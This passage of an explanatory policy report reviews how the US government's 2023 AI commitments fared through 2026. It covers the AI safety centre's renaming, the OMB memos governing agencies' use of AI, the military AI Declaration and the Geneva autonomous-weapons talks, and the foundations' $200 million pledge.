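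A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or let it decline, but it would not by itself make anyone follow the centre's advice. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would go a little further by having the centre license private auditors and requiring frontier companies to hire one, although the companies could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

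### The position in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". This led to the latest renaming of CAISI, which by late October had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its documents use "SI" to mean ordinary AI systems, though researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human.

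In November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that political appointees might soften or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to the president could gain the centre more influence and money. The critics' fear seems better founded, because the White House had already removed one director over his former employer. But events that spring and summer had shown that a testing body far from the president gets ignored.

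In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would check that they complied. He also set up a task force on superintelligence under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. A Democratic and a Republican senator pressed Clayton for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

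The centre continued to produce technical guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The comment period runs to 22 February 2027. NIST also lists recent guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test their models. This useful work is close to what the 2023 fact sheet promised for dangerous capabilities, but NIST lists no equivalent guidance on discrimination, the other half of the mandate.

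### What the draft rules asked of agencies

The draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI, announced in London, were less glamorous than the AI Safety Institute but more important for harms to individuals. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies, published them. The administration didn't need to persuade a company or wait for Congress, because the rules applied to its own agencies.

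The draft singled out uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The White House said such uses could arise in health, education, employment, federal benefits, law enforcement, immigration, transport and critical infrastructure. For example, a program that helps decide who gets a benefit affects rights, and one that helps control a dam affects safety. A program that sorts an office's email would normally affect neither, so an agency could use it without the extra safeguards.

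Suppose a federal agency wanted to use a program to score claims for disability benefits. The rules required the agency to first complete an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, its risks and whether the data suited the task. A careful assessor might notice that the program had learned from people with long medical records. The program could then give low scores to claimants who were just as ill but could rarely afford a doctor.

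The agency would also have to tell the public about the program and consult people on it. Disability groups could raise the same problem at this stage, or one the assessor had missed. The agency would then train the claims officers who use the scores, because they need to know what a low score means and when to overrule it.

Once the program was running, the agency would have to monitor it and reduce any risks it found. If claimants with short records kept winning when officers reviewed their cases, someone should notice and correct the scoring. A woman who lost her claim because of the program could appeal.

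Appeals are the safeguard people notice, but they can't replace the others. In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials. If federal claimants appealed as rarely, an agency that relied on appeals would never learn of most of its mistakes. People denied Social Security disability benefits can already ask for a reconsideration and then a hearing, whether or not a computer was involved. For them, the draft's main improvement would come before any appeal, in the assessment and monitoring.

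### From the draft to the current rules

OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It kept the draft's basic design and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply. After that, agencies had to stop using any covered system that did not meet the requirements, unless they had an extension or a waiver. The memo counted a system as affecting rights when its output was a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on a person's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. It also listed uses that agencies had to presume were covered, including decisions on eligibility for benefits.

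Harris presented the memo to reporters herself. She gave the example of a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that an AI system did not produce racially biased diagnoses before using it to help doctors diagnose patients.

M-24-10 remained in force after Trump revoked Biden's order because OMB had also based the memo on laws passed by Congress, including the AI in Government Act of 2020. On 23 January 2025 Trump ordered OMB to revise it, and on 3 April OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which emphasises faster adoption of AI. The new memo merges the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and keeps most of the required safeguards.

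| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Yes | Yes |
| Continued monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Operator training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Consulting the public | Yes, including affected communities | Yes, including end users |
| Human review and appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Separate duty to check for and reduce discrimination | Yes | No |
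| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No |
| Opting out in favour of a human, where practicable | Yes | No |

The people affected by an agency's decisions lose the most protection. Under M-25-21, the woman in the example could still ask for a human to review her claim. But the agency would no longer have to tell her that a program had helped to refuse it, so she might not know there was anything unusual to challenge. Although an impact assessment should still consider civil rights, the agency has no separate instruction to check whether the program treats some groups worse.

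M-25-21 gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put its safeguards in place for high-impact systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance when following it would seriously obstruct the agency's work, but must report the waiver to OMB. Small, time-limited pilot projects can also be exempt. These exceptions are reasonable in themselves, but the agency that wants to use the system also decides whether they apply.

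OMB added another requirement in December 2025, in memo M-26-04. Agencies that buy large language models must now write into their contracts that the models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. In the memo, "bias" means a political slant in a model's output, whereas Harris had used the word for systems that work worse for some groups of people, such as the facial recognition behind a wrongful arrest.

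All of these memos bind federal executive agencies. They affect companies only through agency contracts, and they don't cover national security systems, Congress, the federal courts, or state and local governments. So they wouldn't have helped Robert Williams, whom city police arrested, and probably wouldn't have helped Gene Lokken, whose insurer was a private company. They also don't apply to a state office that uses its own software to decide on unemployment benefits.

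## What did the military declaration and the foundations' pledge achieve?

OMB's rules for federal agencies don't cover national security systems, so they leave out much military AI. For that, Harris turned to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States had drafted and wanted other governments to endorse. At least 54 states endorsed it, and they held one large meeting on putting the principles into practice, but the process stopped after Trump returned to office in 2025. The effect of the foundations' $200 million is harder to judge, because several foundations were describing money they had already committed.

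### What the Declaration asks of armies

Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, announced the Declaration in The Hague in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). No other country publicly endorsed that version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. It contained one fairly firm limit, that humans should keep control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* called that clause perhaps the most notable. The United States had removed the clause by November, when it released the version that other countries signed.

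The November version has ten measures, which Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, printed with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop it. The main measures are that states should:

- take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that their military AI complies with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight;
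- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems;
- train the people who use a system to understand its limits, so that they don't approve whatever it recommends;
- give each system a well-defined use and test it throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as a way to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.

If an air force buys a program that marks vehicles in drone footage as likely military targets, its lawyers should check whether the planned use is lawful. Its engineers should test the program in the conditions where analysts will use it, because a program trained on desert footage might mistake a snow-covered tractor for a missile launcher. The analysts should learn how often it makes such mistakes.

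Steene and Jenks explain that the "military AI capabilities" covered by the measures include software for payroll, promotions and intelligence as well as weapons. But the Declaration creates no new obligations under international law, and none of its ten measures forbids a particular use of AI. The endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but the Declaration provides for no inspections or penalties. The transparency measure only requires that a country's own defence staff be able to audit its systems.

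### Who signed, and who did not

Harris told her London audience that 30 countries had joined the Declaration. The White House fact sheet lists 31 besides the United States. Most are European, but the list also includes Japan, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Morocco, Liberia and Malawi. The United States, Britain and France had endorsed the Declaration, but the other six states with nuclear weapons, including Russia, China, India and Israel, had not.

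More countries joined quickly, with the South China Morning Post reporting 45 endorsers later that month, including South Korea and the Netherlands. The total reached 54 in March 2024, but the major absentees still had not joined. An article in The Blaze, *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, added Brazil and Saudi Arabia to the four above and quoted a critic who called the group "a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations". The critic mainly objected that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were missing.

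On 19 and 20 March 2024, 161 representatives of 60 countries attended a meeting at the University of Maryland, in person or online. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, an account by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, says South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the countries that explained how they were turning the principles into policy. Bias came up repeatedly, because a system with skewed data could misidentify civilians, with deadly results. The participants planned three working groups, on accountability, oversight and assurance, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. GovConExec reported that the states would meet again in 2025.

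### The American position under Trump

The working groups had about ten months before Trump took office. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reports that the process stopped with the change of administration. It also says the United States now objects to the UN determining the future of AI, arguing that this would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

American diplomats still argue that reliable AI would reduce unintentional harm in war by giving commanders a better picture of events, as they told a UN committee in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). Meanwhile, military adoption has sped up. According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

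The separate REAIM summits have continued without American leadership. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed the final document, down from about 60 at each of the previous two. The United States and China did not endorse it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggested that the summits could take over some of the practical help that the Declaration had previously provided to other militaries.

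The Pentagon may have kept following the practices after the meetings ended, because several of the measures came from its own policies, which applied to American forces whether or not anyone else signed. The measure on senior oversight, for example, resembles an existing Pentagon directive that requires senior review of autonomous weapons. Other countries, especially those with less experience of testing AI, had more to lose when the working groups ended.

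### The Geneva decision

While the Declaration was losing its sponsor, another group of governments was trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They were negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. Midway through the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

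The conference works by consensus, so 98 supporters were not enough. The final session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Russian objections had blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force.

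The decision is some progress because it starts the drafting of international rules after years of slow talks. Agence France-Presse described it as opening a path to an agreement, but noted that the United States and Russia were reluctant to accept a binding one (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The drafting must also proceed by consensus, so any party can still block the result.

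### Did the Declaration get in the way of a treaty?

Supporters of the Declaration think shared norms can change what armies do without a treaty. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, called the Declaration a crucial step towards international standards. Armies are adopting AI now, and UN talks are slow. Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries want to work out how to use AI safely and effectively, and that negotiators risk writing rules for systems they no longer understand. A small defence ministry could copy another country's tests instead of inventing its own. The Declaration also covers a program that marks vehicles in drone footage, which would probably fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons if a person approved every strike.

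Others worry, with some basis, that voluntary principles give governments an excuse to avoid binding limits. CNAS, which wanted more countries to sign the Declaration, noted that the United States has historically resisted full bans in favour of "responsible use", and that the Declaration was an attempt to outline this approach before UN talks on autonomous weapons.

But endorsing the Declaration did not stop governments from seeking a treaty. Belgium and Ireland were on the list of 31, and Austria was to help chair the working groups. All three belonged to a bloc of seven countries that pushed in Geneva to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia, whose objections reportedly decided the outcome, had never endorsed the Declaration. The Trump administration resisted binding rules even after the Declaration's process had stopped, so it evidently did not need the process as an excuse.

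A more serious criticism is that the Declaration may have changed very little. Norms work partly because other governments keep asking whether a country follows them, but in this case they stopped asking within a year of the first meeting. The briefings in Maryland show that some governments were writing policies, though they might have written them anyway. Neither CISSM's account nor Horowitz and Kahn's mentions a system that an army altered or withdrew because of the Declaration.

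### Where the $200 million came from

The White House named ten foundations in the pledge: the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They would form a network to coordinate new grants with five aims: protecting democracy and rights, driving innovation in the public interest, helping workers through AI-driven change, making AI more transparent and accountable, and supporting international rules.

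None of the foundations' five aims mentions catastrophic risk. The foundations' wording of the fourth includes "interpretability", or understanding how a model produces its answers, which many people who worry about extinction also want. A grant for work on bioweapons could perhaps count as supporting international rules. Still, the list mostly covers the harms to individuals and institutions in Harris's four questions, which is narrow for a speech about the full spectrum of risk.

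Harris called the $200 million an "initial commitment" that the foundations had already made, which many listeners probably took to mean new money. The foundations described existing investments. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says that the ten "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", and the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they were "already investing" more than $200 million. On the news site Devex, Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, first wrote that the coalition "will invest" at least $200 million, then reported that it had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more would follow.

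Details from individual foundations also suggest that the pledge included existing work. *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023) reports that Heising-Simons said it would take part through a fund that had already awarded over $3 million in 2023. The three grantees the article names, among them the Algorithmic Justice League, also appear on the Kapor Foundation's list of organisations it was supporting. So most, and possibly all, of the $200 million was money the foundations had spent or promised before Harris spoke. They never published how much of the money was new.

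### What the foundations did next

The clearest example of new funding came from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, which announced an initial $30 million for generative AI in December 2023. Omidyar Network (2023) described the money as part of the White House funders' initiative but did not say whether it was included in the $200 million or additional to it. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called it the first money "out the door" and reported that focus groups commissioned by Omidyar had put racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property ahead of existential risk.

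Some of the money went to groups that test AI systems or hold public forums on how to govern them. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, received funding to bring workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures. Omidyar also planned investments less related to protecting the public, in venture capital funds backing companies that use AI for chip design and electric car batteries.

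The ten foundations promised to meet "in the new year" with people from other sectors to review progress, according to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*. No public report of that meeting or tally of grants made under the pledge can be found, so outsiders cannot tell what the network did. It may have worked privately, as funders' groups often do.

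Some members did continue to work together. In May 2024 Kapor and Omidyar joined the San Francisco Foundation in committing $25 million to fairer uses of AI. Their announcement, *National Funders Commit $25M* (2024), presents the commitment as a response to an order by California's governor and does not mention Harris's initiative.

In 2025, a larger coalition, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years. Six of its ten founding members had joined Harris's initiative: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. Its priorities include democracy, workers, security, education and culture. The earlier cooperation probably helped, since many of the same foundations were funding similar work. But neither the MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, nor Fast Company's interview with two of the coalition's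 leaders, *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, mentions the 2023 pledge.

It has also been more open about its plans. According to Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy*, it set up a pooled fund with its own small staff and announced more than $18 million in grants in May 2026. The amounts Cummings lists don't quite add up to that total, but they include $500,000 for each of twelve organisations and $10 million for a later open call.

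### Three smaller actions

The White House fact sheet also included three actions that Harris did not announce in the speech:

- **Robocalls.** The White House planned a virtual hackathon in which companies would build AI to detect and block unwanted calls, especially those using cloned voices to defraud older people. The Federal Trade Commission ran a separate contest on harmful voice cloning and named its winners in April 2024, but whether the White House held its own is unclear.
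- **Content authentication.** The administration called on all nations to support standards for tracing genuine government content and identifying AI-generated media. By July 2024, according to the White House, NIST had delivered a report on ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, which was advice to the American government and not an international standard.
- **Government use of AI.** The State Department intended to develop a pledge on responsible, rights-respecting use of AI with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries. The coalition later issued a joint statement on responsible government practices for AI, which seems to have been the result.
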